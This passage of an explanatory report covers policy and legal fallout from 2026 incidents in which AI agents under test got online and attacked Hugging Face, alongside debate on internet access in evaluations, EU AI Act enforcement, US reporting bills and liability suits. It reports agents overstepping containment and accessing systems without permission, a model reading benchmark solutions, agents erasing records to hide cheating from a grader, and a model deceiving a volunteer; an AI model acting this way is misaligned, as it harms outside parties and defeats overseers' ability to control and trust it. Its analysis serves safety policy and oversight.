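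Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and has resumed outside hacking tests on that basis. The practices address the failure at Irregular, but they rely on each partner to carry out the checks properly.

### Should tests have internet access?

AISI gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and because the agents needed to download tools. An agent that can't look up a manual or fetch a program may fail at an attack that a criminal's agent would complete. If that low score leads a developer to release the model with weak safeguards, the release could harm many more people than a test could. A model may also behave differently if its isolation indicates that it is being tested.

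One argument for isolating tests from the internet is that connected tests can harm third parties, who never agreed to take part and gain nothing directly. Small risks also add up over many runs. If one connected run in 10,000 harms an outsider, 100,000 runs would harm about ten. Testers can often supply the necessary tools without a connection. Keirstead, a security expert quoted by The Stack, argued that an agent should have to request packages from an outside person or agent, who would then put them in a read-only location. Keirstead also said that high-security tests commonly use hardware data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction.

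Internet access can make a score less accurate. Kimi K3 used its connection to read the benchmark's solutions, which would have inflated its score. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it did not consider open access generally necessary.

Testing models with internet access is most justified when it reveals behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. If its range had been offline, AISI might not have learned that Mythos 5 would deceive a volunteer. But once investigators knew what to look for, Anthropic reproduced severe misconduct by Mythos 5 on a simulated internet. Isolation is therefore the better default, with internet access reserved for questions that a simulation can't answer.

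AISI and Anthropic now both leave room for such exceptions. AISI says it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. When an outside test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This standard is hard to meet because, before a monitor reacts, an agent can send a message that nobody can recall.

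### The European Commission's inquiry

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines under the EU's AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin that its AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

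Virkkunen did not name the recipients (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Zhang Ying (2026), in the legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, dates the first requests to August and says that more than 30 developers received them. The October reports may describe the same requests or a second round.

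Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report on 6 December that the European Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had not yet found that either company broke the law. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

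The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. Zhang notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a developer puts an agent into service when it escapes from a test.

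A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested another basis for a case, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally.

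Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording that Zhang describes, because harming a company in the EU is different from putting a model on the EU market. The Commission's reading arguably fits the purpose of a research exemption better, since ordinary research doesn't break into other companies' systems. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was publicly available. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it focused on that model, or on how OpenAI manages risk across all its models, rather than on the internal model alone.

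### Reporting laws in the United States

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill in July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the plan two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

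The bill's definition of a covered incident includes a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, regardless of how much damage results. The attack on Hugging Face would fit that description, but the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters can't have written the exclusion in response to it.

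A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", a phrase that describes an ExploitGym run well. The exclusion might not cover the internet access in May, because that happened during training runs.

Excluding tests makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report much of their ordinary work. But the bill could exclude only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, which would keep routine findings out of the reports and still cover an attack on another company.

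State laws also leave gaps. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 counts the computing power used to retrain a model towards its threshold, and a new Illinois law covers development as well as release. But the main disclosure duties arise when a developer deploys a model. The laws regulate work before deployment mostly indirectly, through assessments of the risks from internal use and, in Illinois, yearly outside audits.

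SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Most categories of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the companies reported none of these from the summer's cases. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

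OpenAI's agents might fall partly within that category. Some tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from an automated grader, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. However, OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and lawyers could dispute whether the conduct showed enough additional risk.

Even a law that clearly covered the incident might not have prevented the attack. If the 15-day reporting period had started with the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the intrusion began. A reporting duty is more useful for warning other developers, several of which used the same outside tester.

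### Liability for access that nobody intended

Zhang notes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a series of crimes. Hacking laws are hard to apply to an AI agent because they usually depend on what a person intended or knew. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires someone to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised, and the main American federal statute applies to intentional access. OpenAI had meant its agents to stay offline, and it didn't realise they had accessed Hugging Face until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

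A civil case in California may test how far a company is responsible for what its AI agents do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under the state's computer crime law. The non-profit argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

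The law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the non-profit also relies on a California rule, in effect since January 2026. Under that rule, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

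This rule removes one defence, but it doesn't obviously prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The non-profit could argue that the agents' knowledge counts as the company's, since some agents wrote that they were overstepping, but this argument would make developers liable for a wide range of agent behaviour. It could also argue that OpenAI knew enough from the warnings of May and June, which depends on what particular employees understood at the time.

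State governments have focused more on OpenAI's precautions. In August, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced that 15 states were seeking answers from the company (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The office also wrongly stated that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), the coalition argued that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws.

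California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested the technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026) and described the problem as one faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

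Other developers also had incidents, but OpenAI's staff had seen agents get online and attack the package service weeks before the intrusion. California's allegation concerns what OpenAI knew about its safeguards, which may be easier to prove than knowledge of the break-in. OpenAI has already published much of the evidence, including the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.
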